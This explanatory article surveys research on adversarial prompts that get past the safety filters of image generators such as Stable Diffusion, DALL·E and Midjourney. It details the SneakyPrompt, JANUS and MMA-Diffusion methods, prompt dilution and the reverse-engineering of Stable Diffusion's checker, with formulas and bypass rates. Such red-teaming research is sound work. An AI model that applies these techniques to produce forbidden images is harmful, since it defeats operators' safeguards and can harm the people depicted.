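# Adversarial prompts that bypass the safety filters of image generators

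## How hosted image generators screen prompts and pictures

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some generators run on the user's own machine, such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI published in full for anyone to download in August 2022. Hosted generators, such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E, run on company servers, and users send prompts through a website, an app or a programming interface. Every prompt and picture passes through the company's servers, so the company can screen both.

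Each hosted service sets its own policy on what to screen for. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), a study of how robust such screening is, lists 11 categories that DALL·E 2 filtered, including hate, harassment, sexual content and self-harm, while Midjourney blocked anything that would exceed a PG-13 film rating. An adversarial prompt passes the screening but still produces a picture close to the forbidden one. Its writer changes only the wording of the prompt, not the model.

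### One request, step by step

*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes how an image generator processes a request. After an optional rewriting step, a text encoder converts the prompt into numerical form, which the image model uses to generate a picture. An operator can place filters at four points in this process. Three act on the text or its numerical form before the picture is generated, and the fourth acts on the finished picture.

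The prompt filter may be just a word list. If "cat" is on the list, the service rejects any prompt containing it. Checking the list takes almost no compute, but it misses synonyms that aren't on it. It also ignores grammar, so it blocks a request for a room without a cat.

Large services now use language models for this screening. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for its September 2026 image model, describes two checks before generation. A language model compares the request with company policy and refuses what violates it. A separate monitor then checks all the text and pictures that go to the image generator. It has to check both because users can upload photographs for editing, and a harmless sentence and a harmless photograph can produce a forbidden edit when combined.

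Some services then revise the prompt. OpenAI introduced this step with DALL·E 3 to improve the pictures: a language model expands a short request into a fuller description, because the image model does better with more detail. The language model can also screen prompts by refusing a request or toning it down. Its output varies from run to run, so it may refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time. Operators can therefore choose between rejecting prompts and rewriting them. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro tended to alter prompts to produce a milder picture, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocked a request or let it through unchanged, and what got through was often highly toxic. On the same benchmark, only 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results and 40% of Seedream's were safe.

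The text encoder then converts the final wording into numbers that steer the image model. Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 are diffusion models. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) explains that engineers train such models by adding noise to real pictures step by step until nothing of the pictures remains, while a neural network learns to predict that noise so that it can remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from random noise and cleans it up, over as many as 1,000 steps in early designs, while the numbers from the text encoder pull the result towards the description. Because the starting noise is random, one prompt gives a different picture on every run, and a checker may pass one picture and block the next.

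OpenAI (2025) built GPT-4o's image generator into ChatGPT as an autoregressive model, which produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The chat model could refuse a request, and the system could block the prompt or the output. In OpenAI's tests, prompt and output blocking alone avoided violating output in 95.5% of conversations and allowed the system to comply with 94.1% of legitimate requests. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the first figure to 97.1% but lowered the second to 85.6%.

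The last stage is the image checker, which examines the finished picture before the user gets it. In Images 2.5, the same monitor that checks the inputs does this. OpenAI tested the whole chain on prompts it had written to provoke violations. With the model's Sunburst version, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a violating picture that would have reached the user. Reliance on the safeguards varied widely by subject. Of the political prompts, 90.4% produced a harmless picture, but only 10.4% of the sexual ones did, and the safeguards had to stop 89.1%. The test used a fixed set of prompts, whereas a real attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

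ChatGPT Images 2.6, which followed within two months, can make short animations, which pose a new problem for the image checker. The movement or the order of the frames can break the rules even when each frame is harmless on its own, according to Arab 48's account of OpenAI's system card, *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). OpenAI set some stricter rules for animations than for still pictures and conceded that such violations remain hard to detect. In its internal evaluation of images, which used 3,077 hard prompts, violating results that the safeguards missed came to 1.72% and 2.14% for the model's two versions. These rates are higher than those for 2.5, but OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference between the two releases. The rates can't be applied to the 4 billion pictures a week that OpenAI reports for its services, because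 ordinary users don't send prompts that a safety team designed to make the safeguards fail.

### Tokens, embeddings and CLIP

Many attacks exploit the step that converts words into numbers. A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The original version of CLIP, the model that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and took at most 76 at a time. If a string isn't in any dictionary, the encoder still accepts it, splitting it into fragments from its vocabulary and processing them like any other text.

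From the tokens the encoder computes an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

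*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which places pictures and texts in one embedding space. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Afterwards, the words "a sleeping cat" and a photograph of a sleeping cat have embeddings that lie close together. This is why CLIP is used both to generate pictures and to screen them. Its text encoder can steer an image model, and its two encoders together can test a picture against a written concept.

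### Filters on text, on pictures and on both

Yang and colleagues found no published classification of safety filters, so they drew up their own, with three types. A text-based filter checks the prompt or its embedding. It can match words against a list, or it can block every prompt whose embedding falls within a set distance of a forbidden word, so that a ban on "cat" also blocks "kitten". An image-based filter checks the picture, regardless of how the prompt is worded. It is typically a classifier trained on labelled pictures, in this study pictures with and without cats and dogs. A text-image-based filter combines text and image representations, for instance by computing the cosine similarity between the embedding of a picture and that of a text.

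Stable Diffusion's original checker is of the text-image type. Its code was public though undocumented, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from it how the checker operates:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding.
2. The checker computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and 17 fixed text embeddings, each of which stands for a forbidden concept.
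3. If any of the 17 values exceeds the threshold for its concept, the user gets a black image.

The checker also has three "special care" concepts, all depictions of children. When a picture comes close to one of them, the checker becomes stricter by lowering its thresholds for the other 17 concepts. The only text it uses is the list of concepts, not the user's prompt, so it screens only the image.

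The developers had published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them. They told Rando and colleagues that this was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of candidate words through CLIP and compared the results with the published embeddings, much as one recovers a weak password from its scrambled form. They recovered 15 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity and sex. The list did not include violence, so violent pictures passed the filter without an adversarial prompt.

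The checker also blocked harmless pictures. It blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when Rando and colleagues replaced him with Joe Biden or "a man". A filter with a cosine similarity threshold blocks pictures based on the associations CLIP has learned, which may not match anyone's policy.

### Two conditions for an adversarial prompt

Yang and colleagues give a formal definition. Write M(p) for the picture that the model M makes from a prompt p, and F for the filter, with F(M, p) = 1 if the filter judges the result sensitive and 0 if it does not. Take a target prompt pₜ, a plain request that the filter blocks, so that F(M, pₜ) = 1. Another prompt pₐ is adversarial relative to pₜ if

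- F(M, pₐ) = 0, so the filter lets it pass, and
- M(pₐ) shows much the same thing as M(pₜ).

To illustrate the definition without offensive pictures, Yang and colleagues added a filter to DALL·E 2 that blocked cats and dogs. An adversarial prompt had to pass this filter and still produce a picture of a blocked animal. A request for a teapot on a windowsill isn't adversarial because, although it passes the filter, the picture contains no cat or dog. A request for "a small pet that purrs" might well produce a cat, but it fails if the filter blocks it. Yang and colleagues replaced "cat" or "dog" with invented words, and the resulting prompts met both conditions.

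A prompt can pass the filter and still produce a forbidden image because the filter and the image model separate permitted from forbidden prompts at different boundaries. Yang and colleagues picture all prompts with roughly the target's meaning as a small ball in embedding space. If the filter's boundary cuts through the ball, the prompts on the permitted side are adversarial. Earlier attacks on text classifiers, such as TextBugger, aimed only to cross the boundary, so the altered prompt could leave the ball and lose the forbidden meaning.

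Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) use a looser definition in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, in which the attacker tries to maximize the expected harmfulness of the output while keeping the prompt's visible toxicity below a threshold. This objective includes no image checker, and because it has no target prompt, any harmful picture counts, even if it isn't the one the attacker wanted. Results under this definition are not directly comparable with results under the stricter pair of conditions.

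### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of finding an adversarial prompt depends on what the attacker can observe. Liu and colleagues distinguish three degrees of access. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A gray-box attacker has the encoder. A black-box attacker, such as someone with an ordinary account at a hosted service, can only send inputs and collect outputs.

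Even with black-box access, an attacker learns from each refusal or black image that the prompt was blocked, and DALL·E 3 also returned the revised prompt with the picture. Yang and colleagues assume that every query costs the attacker money, while Villa and colleagues assume unlimited queries. This difference matters for any attack that needs many tries. An attacker can also save queries by reusing a prompt that worked before, though a different random seed may produce a different result.

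An attacker can partly replace what the service keeps hidden. Yang and colleagues give their attacker a surrogate encoder, a public text encoder that the attacker runs on their own computer and can query without limit or charge. For Stable Diffusion, the surrogate can be the same CLIP model that the generator uses, which gives the attacker close to gray-box access. DALL·E 2 relied on a CLIP model that OpenAI had not released, so the attacker must use a related public model and rely on transfer, meaning that a prompt that works against one encoder must also work against the other.

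None of this changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it draws. Truong and colleagues treat attacks on the weights separately. In a backdoor attack, someone manipulates the training data and the training objective so that a hidden trigger later makes the model produce a picture the attacker chose. This mainly endangers people who download models from public platforms, because customers of a hosted service cannot access the weights. People who run an open model at home can remove the image checker from the code and need no adversarial prompt, so filter evasion is mainly a problem for closed products.

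### Prompt dilution

Early work on evasion was manual. Rando and colleagues found that they could weaken Stable Diffusion's checker by surrounding the forbidden subject with unrelated detail, a method they named prompt dilution. If a checker of the same design had "cat" as its concept, a close portrait of a cat would score high. A crowded street market with a cat under one of the stalls would score lower, because the embedding represents the whole scene and the cat contributes only a little to it. The method works without any knowledge of the concepts on the checker's list.

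The success rate of prompt dilution, which adds extra scenery to a forbidden request, is less certain than later citations suggest. Rando and colleagues reported that one example prompt evaded the checker about half the time, and Villa and colleagues cite roughly 50% as the technique's success rate. Yang and colleagues measured a bypass rate of 23.51% on Stable Diffusion, and none of the diluted prompts got past DALL·E 2. This is probably because DALL·E 2 also screened the text, and adding scenery doesn't remove the forbidden word. To pass such a filter, the attacker has to replace the word, and Yang and colleagues automated the search for replacements.

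## Searching for substitute tokens by querying the service

A program can find a replacement for a blocked word by repeatedly swapping the word, sending the new prompt to the service and examining what comes back. Yang and colleagues built SneakyPrompt, which they describe as the first program to automate this against the filters of image generators. They posted the first version of their paper in May 2023 and the final one in November, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted it for 2024.

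### The search loop

SneakyPrompt needs black-box access to the service and, on the attacker's own computer, a surrogate encoder and a public CLIP model that can embed pictures. Two consumer graphics cards were enough for all the experiments. For each target prompt, the program goes through six steps:

1. It finds the word to replace by comparing the prompt with a public list of sensitive words. If nothing matches, it deletes each word in turn and checks how far a text classifier's estimate that the prompt is unsafe falls. The word whose removal lowers the estimate most is the one to replace.
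2. The surrogate encoder computes the embedding of the target prompt. This embedding stays fixed and serves as the standard for every later attempt.
3. The program draws a few tokens from CLIP's vocabulary and puts them in place of the word. The rest of the sentence stays as it was.
4. It sends the new prompt to the service and notes whether a filter blocked it.
5. If a picture comes back, the program computes the similarity between the picture's embedding and the embedding of the target prompt.
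6. It uses the result to adjust how it draws tokens, then returns to step 3. It stops when a picture is similar enough to the target or when it has used up its queries, in which case it keeps the best picture so far.

The search is difficult because there are so many possible substitutes. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so there are more than 100 trillion possible three-token substitutes. Yang and colleagues left out long tokens, but that still leaves far too many combinations to try.

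They therefore let a small neural network, the policy network, choose the tokens, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions rather than from labelled examples. The reward for query number q is

r_q = sim(M(pₐ), Ê(pₜ)), if F(M, pₐ) = 0

r_q = −q / (10Q), if F(M, pₐ) = 1

Here Ê is the surrogate encoder, sim is the cosine similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Q is the maximum number of queries the attacker will make. The reward for a prompt that passes the filter is the similarity between its image and the target prompt's text, while a blocked prompt receives a penalty that grows with the number of queries made so far. If Q were 100, the penalty would be 0.01 for a refusal on the tenth query and 0.05 for one on the fiftieth.

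After each query the program takes one small step to lower

loss = −r_q · ln P(C)

where P(C) is the probability that the policy network gives to the substitute C it has just tried. With a positive reward, lowering the loss raises P(C), and the network becomes more likely to propose C and substitutes like it. With a negative reward, P(C) falls. The penalty can never exceed 0.1, whereas a pass can earn up to 1, so the network learns much more from a good picture than from a refusal.

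Two further rules reduce the number of queries. After several refusals in a row, the program replaces one more word of the prompt, which gives it more options. It also ends the search early if it has replaced too much of the sentence or if the rewards have stopped changing.

### The loop on a filter for cats and dogs

Yang and colleagues also ran Stable Diffusion's output through an image classifier that blocks cats and dogs, and had ChatGPT write 100 prompts about the two animals. As an invented example of such a search, suppose the target prompt asks for a cat asleep on a windowsill, the attacker will pay for 100 queries, and a similarity of 0.6 is good enough.

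On the first query, the program replaces "cat" with a substitute, A. The generator draws a cat in full view, the classifier detects it, and the program receives a black image and a reward of −0.001. The second substitute, B, produces an empty windowsill, which passes the classifier but has a similarity to the target of only 0.3. The program makes B slightly more likely, because an irrelevant picture still gets a higher reward than a refusal. Substitute C produces a cat curled up half behind a curtain. The classifier misses it, the similarity is 0.7, and the search ends.

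With an image classifier, the hard part is getting a cat drawn in a way that the classifier overlooks. A word list blocks only the words it contains, so almost any substitute passes, and the program has to find one that still produces a cat. The word list was the easiest filter to beat, taking 2.26 queries on average.

### Why a meaningless string can steer the picture

The text encoder gives an embedding to any string of tokens, whether or not it forms a real word, so some of the trillions of possible strings steer the model towards a cat even though no reader would connect them with one. CLIP learned from human-written captions, so its training did little to separate the concept "cat" from strings that never occur in captions.

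Researchers knew of the effect before SneakyPrompt. Discover Magazine's *Made-Up Words Trick AI Text-To-Image Generators* describes a scientist who designed nonsense words to test whether they could fool image generators, much as crafted patterns fool face recognition. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Millière, which combined words from different languages for the same purpose. SneakyPrompt's substitutes in the published cat-and-dog examples are mostly ordinary English words and names unrelated to animals.

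The words that the program leaves unchanged also help. The published examples still mention petting, a wet nose or an owner, and a generator might well draw a pet from those clues. Yang and colleagues don't report what happens if one deletes the animal's name without replacing it, so their results don't separate the effect of the substitute from that of the surrounding sentence.

They checked that the adversarial prompts fall, as their theory predicts, on the permitted side of the filter's boundary but still close to the target in meaning. They rescaled each filter's output so that anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. The average for Stable Diffusion's original checker fell from 0.546 for the target prompts to 0.441 for the adversarial ones, and the average for a text classifier fell from 0.976 to 0.482. Most of the filters' averages for adversarial prompts were only a little below 0.5, as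 one would expect from a search that stops at the first satisfactory picture. The similarity between picture and target wording hardly changed, from 0.298 for pictures made from the target prompts with the filter removed to between 0.267 and 0.289 for the adversarial prompts.

### Results on Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote 200 unsafe target prompts for the main experiment. Yang and colleagues tested six filters on Stable Diffusion and the undisclosed filter of DALL·E 2. One of the six, the cat-and-dog classifier, had its own 100 prompts. In the table, "new search" means the program looks for a fresh adversarial prompt each time, and "re-use" means someone sends a successful prompt again.

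| Filter | Target prompts blocked | Bypass rate, new search | Queries per search | Bypass rate, re-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion checker | 63% | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
| Classifier on CLIP image embeddings | 82% | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
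| Cat-and-dog image classifier | 81% | 99.43% | 17.25 | 59.25% |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | 100% | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

Across the six filters on Stable Diffusion, the average bypass rate was 96.37%, with 14.68 queries per search. Without the cat-and-dog classifier, the averages were 95.77% and 14.18, so including this harmless test had little effect on them. The original checker blocked only 63% of the unsafe prompts even without an attack.

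The bypass rate doesn't show whether a picture was still unsafe, so Yang and colleagues also compared the pictures with a collection of real unsafe images. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two collections are more alike. Unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion without a filter scored 113.20, and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299.06. The adversarial pictures that got past the original checker scored 132.01, close to the unfiltered ones. Those that got past the text classifier scored 183.75, and those from DALL·E 2 scored 187.26. The harder filters therefore removed some of the content the attacker wanted, as well as requiring more queries. FID compares whole collections, however, so it can't give the share of individual pictures that were unsafe.

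Yang and colleagues conclude that larger filters resist attacks better, because the text classifier, with 67 million parameters, was the only filter on Stable Diffusion to hold the bypass rate well below 100%. Their other results fit less well. The classifier on CLIP embeddings, with about 216,000 parameters, blocked more of the target prompts and took more queries to bypass than the plain image classifier, which has ten times as many. The embedding classifier's count excludes the CLIP model that supplies its input, which may explain the difference. Six filters of different types are too few to isolate the effect of size.

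DALL·E 2 was the harder test, because the attacker knew neither its filter nor its text encoder. SneakyPrompt got past it with 57.15% of the prompts. Three older tools for fooling text classifiers, TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, succeeded with at most 1%, and none of the hand-written prompts worked. SneakyPrompt's number of queries averaged 24.49, with a standard deviation of 20.85. The conference's reviewers objected that DALL·E 2's was the only closed filter in the study. Yang and colleagues agreed that more tests would strengthen the paper but said many other services charged too much or had no well-documented programming interface.

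They reported their findings to OpenAI through its online portal and by email but received no response. They also informed Stability AI in a video call, and the company wanted to develop stronger filters with them.

### What the learning saves

Yang and colleagues also tested SneakyPrompt against the original checker using simpler ways of choosing tokens as baselines. One of these, brute force, draws every token at random. It always found a prompt that passed, but needed 1,094 queries on average, compared with 9.51 for reinforcement learning.

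Greedy search picks the substitute's first token at random, then repeatedly adds whichever token brings the substitute closest to the target prompt in the surrogate encoder's embedding space. Beam search does the same but keeps several partial substitutes and drops the worst at each stage, so one poor early choice matters less. Greedy search took 189 queries and had a bypass rate of only 78.21%, while beam search took 405 and reached only 87.42%. Both methods choose tokens solely for closeness to the target, but a very close substitute is more likely to produce a picture that the checker blocks. Reinforcement learning also takes into account whether the checker blocks the picture.

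The learning itself contributes less than the factor of 115 suggests. The policy network starts from random values for every target prompt and gets only nine or ten small adjustments, one per query. The version with reinforcement learning also stops early when progress stalls, while brute force was allowed many more queries. Yang and colleagues credit both the early stopping and the learning but report no run that separates the two.

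TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, is a stronger baseline. It passed the original checker 99.20% of the time but needed an average of 27.56 queries, about three times as many as SneakyPrompt. Its main weakness was that its images resembled real unsafe images less closely, with an FID of 180.05 compared with SneakyPrompt's 132.01.

An attacker who pays for each query can save money by sending fewer of them. In a variant of SneakyPrompt, the program compares each candidate's wording with the target's on the attacker's own computer, and sends a prompt to the service only when the two are close enough. This cut the average to 2.18 queries and still gave a bypass rate of 96.42%. The pictures resembled the target less because the program no longer used them to measure similarity.

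Keeping the text encoder secret hardly slows the search. Yang and colleagues compared a surrogate identical to Stable Diffusion's encoder with a different one. Both gave a bypass rate of 100%, and the search averaged 9.60 queries with the identical encoder and 9.51 with the other. The identical encoder's only advantage was that its pictures were somewhat closer to the target. In the standard version of the attack, the surrogate encodes only the target prompt, and the program gets all its other information from the service's pictures and refusals.

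### Using a successful prompt again

Because re-use saves queries, Yang and colleagues treat it as the usual case. They measured it only on prompts that had already passed once.

Re-used prompts always bypassed the word list and the text classifier. The results of these filters depend only on the words, so the same prompt gets the same result until the operator changes the filter. A filter built on a language model may be less consistent. The bypass rate fell to about 70% against the original checker and the two image classifiers for unsafe content, and to 59.25% against the cat-and-dog classifier.

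The bypass rate should drop when prompts are reused, because the search keeps any prompt that has passed once, including those that passed only because of the random starting noise. In the invented example, substitute C passed because the generator happened to put the cat behind a curtain. With a different random seed, the generator may put the cat in the middle of the picture, where the classifier recognizes it.

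A 70% success rate leaves the operator with limited protection, because a user can submit the same prompt again. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 91% with two attempts and 97% with three. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because some prompts pass almost every time and others hardly ever do.

Prompts from other methods passed less often when re-used. Against the original checker, those from the three text-classifier tools passed between 27% and 39% of the time. The final version of the paper gives 33.30% for prompt dilution, rather than 23.51%. Yang and colleagues attribute the text tools' poor results to their small edits and synonyms, which stop working when the seed changes. When they required a closer match with the target from SneakyPrompt, its bypass rate on re-use also dropped, because the checker more easily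 recognizes a picture that shows the forbidden subject more plainly.

On DALL·E 2, every successful prompt passed the filter again when re-used. This suggests that the filter relied mainly on the text, although OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it worked. However, passing the filter didn't guarantee an image of the forbidden subject. The images' FID from real unsafe images rose from 187.26 in the original search to 243.25 on re-use, about halfway to the 299.06 of the cat and dog pictures.

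### JANUS: learning a mixture of prompts

SneakyPrompt rewards a picture for its similarity to the target, and similarity is a loose measure. In CLIP's embedding space, a picture of an empty cat basket may lie close to the words "a cat in a basket". Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *JANUS*, noting that a picture of a clothed person can score well against a request for a nude one. Their method, presented at CVPR 2026, a major computer vision conference, keeps the cycle of queries and rewards but changes both the reward and what the program learns.

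The new reward is

R(p) = C(p, M(p)) · S(M(p)) − log p_α(p)

C is 1 if the prompt and its picture pass the filters and 0 if not, the reverse of F above. S is the score that a separate detector gives the picture for harmful content. Because the two are multiplied, this part is zero for any picture that the filters block, even a harmful one, and for any picture that passes but scores zero for harm. If S came from a cat detector, this part would be zero for the empty basket. In the last term, p_α(p) is the probability that the program proposes the prompt p. The term favours unlikely prompts, which keeps the program from settling on a single one too soon.

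The formula follows from a more general aim, to make the program's distribution of prompts resemble an ideal distribution q* of successful ones. Nobody knows q*, so Zheng and colleagues define it through an energy, E(p) = −C · S, which is low for good prompts, and let q*(p) be proportional to e^(−E(p)). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, then becomes

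D(p_α ‖ q*) = 𝔼[log p_α(p) − log q*(p)] = 𝔼[E(p) + log p_α(p)] + constant

where 𝔼 is the average over prompts drawn from p_α. The expression inside the last average is −R(p), so bringing the two distributions together amounts to raising the average reward.

Similarity to the target no longer appears in the reward, because JANUS builds it into the way it proposes prompts. It takes the target prompt and a clean copy without the words on a list of sensitive terms. For the cat prompt, the clean copy would mention something asleep on a windowsill but no cat. Around each of the two, the program fits a distribution of prompts with similar embeddings, N_t for the target and N_c for the clean copy, and then mixes them:

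p_α = αN_t + (1 − α)N_c

If α is 0.3, three in ten prompts come from the neighbourhood of the target and seven in ten from the neighbourhood of the clean copy. During the queries, the program adjusts only the number α, whereas SneakyPrompt adjusts a whole neural network. Prompts from a low α tend to pass the text filter but produce milder images, while a high α gives more explicit prompts that the filter catches. In the experiments, no fixed α did as well as one learned from the service's responses.

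Zheng and colleagues prove that the mixture preserves some of the meaning. If prompts from N_t have an average similarity to the target of 0.8 and prompts from N_c average 0.5, the mixture's average can't fall below 0.5. This is true of any weighted average, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular prompt will be close to the target. The bound is also of little use when the forbidden meaning lies entirely in the deleted word, because the clean copy is then far from the target.

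JANUS's prompts may be unreadable, because the method starts from random strings and its reward doesn't favour fluent English. A filter for meaningless words could therefore block them, as it could SneakyPrompt's, although Zheng and colleagues describe JANUS's prompts as ostensibly benign.

### What JANUS achieved and what it cost

The tests used 200 unsafe prompts that people had written for Civitai, a website for sharing image models, with ten adversarial versions of each. The success measure, ASR-8, is stricter than SneakyPrompt's bypass rate. An adversarial prompt has to pass the text filter, and at least one of eight pictures has to pass the image checker and be classified as unsafe by an independent detector. The two open models in the table are newer releases of Stable Diffusion.

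| System | JANUS prompts past the text filter | ASR-8, JANUS | ASR-8, SneakyPrompt | ASR-8, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 94.25% | 43.15% | 11.24% | 25.30% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 94.25% | 58.20% | 18.49% | 24.26% |
| DALL·E 3 | 12.98% | 3.39% | 0.72% | 2.13% |
| Midjourney | 40.70% | 2.59% | 1.73% | 2.07% |

JANUS was clearly ahead on the open models. For both generators, 94.25% of its prompts passed the text filter, which suggests that the same classifier screened them, so the figure reflects a weakness in that classifier more than in the generators. A version with a single distribution got slightly more prompts past the text filter (97.00%), but its ASR-8 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was only 26.87%, against 44.50% for the full method in the same comparison. The mixture evidently helps most with the image checker.

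The lead is much smaller on the hosted services, and the figures are less reliable. Zheng and colleagues define ASR-8 as the rate of passing the text filter multiplied by the success rate among prompts that pass. For DALL·E 3 they give these rates as 12.98% and 12.62%, which multiply to 1.64%, about half the 3.39% they report. In another table, they list 1.39% for the full method. For Midjourney they report an ASR-8 of 6.20% in the text, but that is the success rate among prompts that passed the text filter, and the overall rate was 2.59%. On either service, only a few in a hundred JANUS prompts produced an unsafe picture within eight tries. With one picture per prompt, none did on DALL·E 3. An attacker who tries all ten versions of a request would succeed on a larger share of requests, but the paper doesn't report that share.

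On Stable Diffusion 3.5, JANUS took an average of 87.57 seconds per successful prompt, slightly longer than SneakyPrompt's 82.31. Both were much faster than MMA and MMP, two older methods that optimize the prompt token by token and took 1,551 and 1,098 seconds. Neither JANUS nor SneakyPrompt needs a large language model, although Zheng and colleagues claim this as an advantage of JANUS over SneakyPrompt. SneakyPrompt's policy network is an LSTM, a much smaller kind of network, and GPT-3.5 was used only to write the test prompts. For an attack on a hosted service, the number of paid queries matters more than computing time, but Zheng and colleagues don't report it for JANUS.

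*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that changing single tokens is unreliable against newer filters, which use language models to detect the intent behind keywords. It adds that existing attacks either lost the intended meaning or needed too many queries. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2026), Jiang, Hu and colleagues, several of whom worked on SneakyPrompt, use a language model to write adversarial prompts without querying the service. In tests on five safeguards, their method outperformed earlier attacks that send no queries, and it also made query-based attacks more effective.

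## Passing the prompt filter and the image checker at once

SneakyPrompt's tests on Stable Diffusion used one filter at a time. Many hosted services screen each request at least twice, first checking the prompt and then the finished picture, so an attack has to pass both checks.

### Why two checks are harder to pass than one

The chance of passing both checks is

P(both) = P(text) × P(image | text)

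where the last factor is the share of prompts past the prompt filter whose pictures also pass the image checker. If half of an attacker's prompts pass the first check and half of those pass the second, only a quarter get through.

Many papers report the pass rates for the prompt filter and the image checker separately, each measured on all the prompts. Multiplying the two rates gives only a guess at the share of prompts that pass both, because the prompts that fail one check may be the same ones that fail the other. If the rates are a and b, the joint rate is at most the smaller of the two and at least a + b − 1. For example, rates of 80% and 70% mean that between 50% and 70% of the prompts pass both.

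Passing both checks also places conflicting demands on the wording. A prompt vague enough to pass a filter for cats may produce a picture without one, while a prompt precise enough to produce a cat in full view results in a picture that the image checker can easily block. The attacker also learns nothing about the image checker until a prompt passes the prompt filter, so each earlier refusal uses up a query and provides information only about the prompt filter.

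*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023; presented at CVPR 2024) attacks the two checks separately. It changes the words of the prompt to get past the prompt filter, and changes only a picture that the user uploads for editing to get past the image checker. The work is by a different group from the one behind SneakyPrompt.

### A new prompt from random characters

SneakyPrompt keeps most of the target prompt and replaces the blocked word. MMA-Diffusion discards the whole sentence, starts from random characters and looks for the string that solves

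maximize cos(τ(pₐ), τ(pₜ)), where pₐ contains no word on the list

Here τ is the text encoder, pₜ the target prompt and pₐ the adversarial prompt. The target prompt would score 1, but the list rules it out. For a request for a sleeping cat, the list might contain "cat", "kitten" and "feline", and the program would look for the string of other tokens whose embedding points closest to the direction of the target's. The image model receives only the embedding, so it should draw much the same picture if the two embeddings match closely.

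Tokens are discrete, so the program can't adjust a word gradually as it could a pixel. Instead, it uses the encoder's gradients to estimate how much putting each token in the vocabulary at each position in the string would raise the similarity. It then tries random combinations of the most promising swaps, computes the real similarity of each, and keeps the best one for the next round. To enforce the list, the program sets the gradient of every listed token to minus infinity, which keeps those tokens out of the ranking.

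The search requires access to the text encoder's inner workings but sends no queries to the service. It took about six minutes per prompt on one graphics card. The objective assumes that the prompt filter is a word list, so an attacker targeting a hosted generator has to guess which words the operator blocks. The attacker also has to rely on prompts found using a public model working on the hosted one.

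### What the results on open models measure

Yang and colleagues took 1,000 captions of sexual content from a public collection. They kept only captions whose images triggered Stable Diffusion's checker, but no longer did after they deleted the sensitive words. This control, which SneakyPrompt's experiments lacked, makes it unlikely that the remaining innocent words were enough to produce the forbidden image.

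The researchers searched for adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then tried the same prompts on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Safe Latent Diffusion. SDXL has a different structure and uses two text encoders. Safe Latent Diffusion has the same structure as Stable Diffusion 1.5 but steers each image away from a fixed set of unsafe concepts while generating it. For comparison, the researchers used about 1,000 sexual prompts written by people. All figures are averages over three automatic detectors.

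| Model | ASR-1 | ASR-4 | ASR-4, human-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67.54% | 83.37% | 61.27% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 44.84% | 73.70% | 7.29% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 53.37% | 76.73% | 33.44% |

The prompts lost less than ten points of ASR-4 on SDXL. One of SDXL's two text encoders is the CLIP model that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, so only the other was new to the attack. Yang and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar training data, which leads encoders with different structures to learn similar embedding spaces, but the shared encoder probably also helped. The transfer was weaker on an open re-implementation of DALL·E 2, where the attack succeeded only 4.92% of the time with one picture per prompt and 59.66% with 25.

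These figures are weak evidence about filters. In the tests on open models, the attack had already excluded the words on the prompt filter's list, so the adversarial prompts were almost certain to pass.

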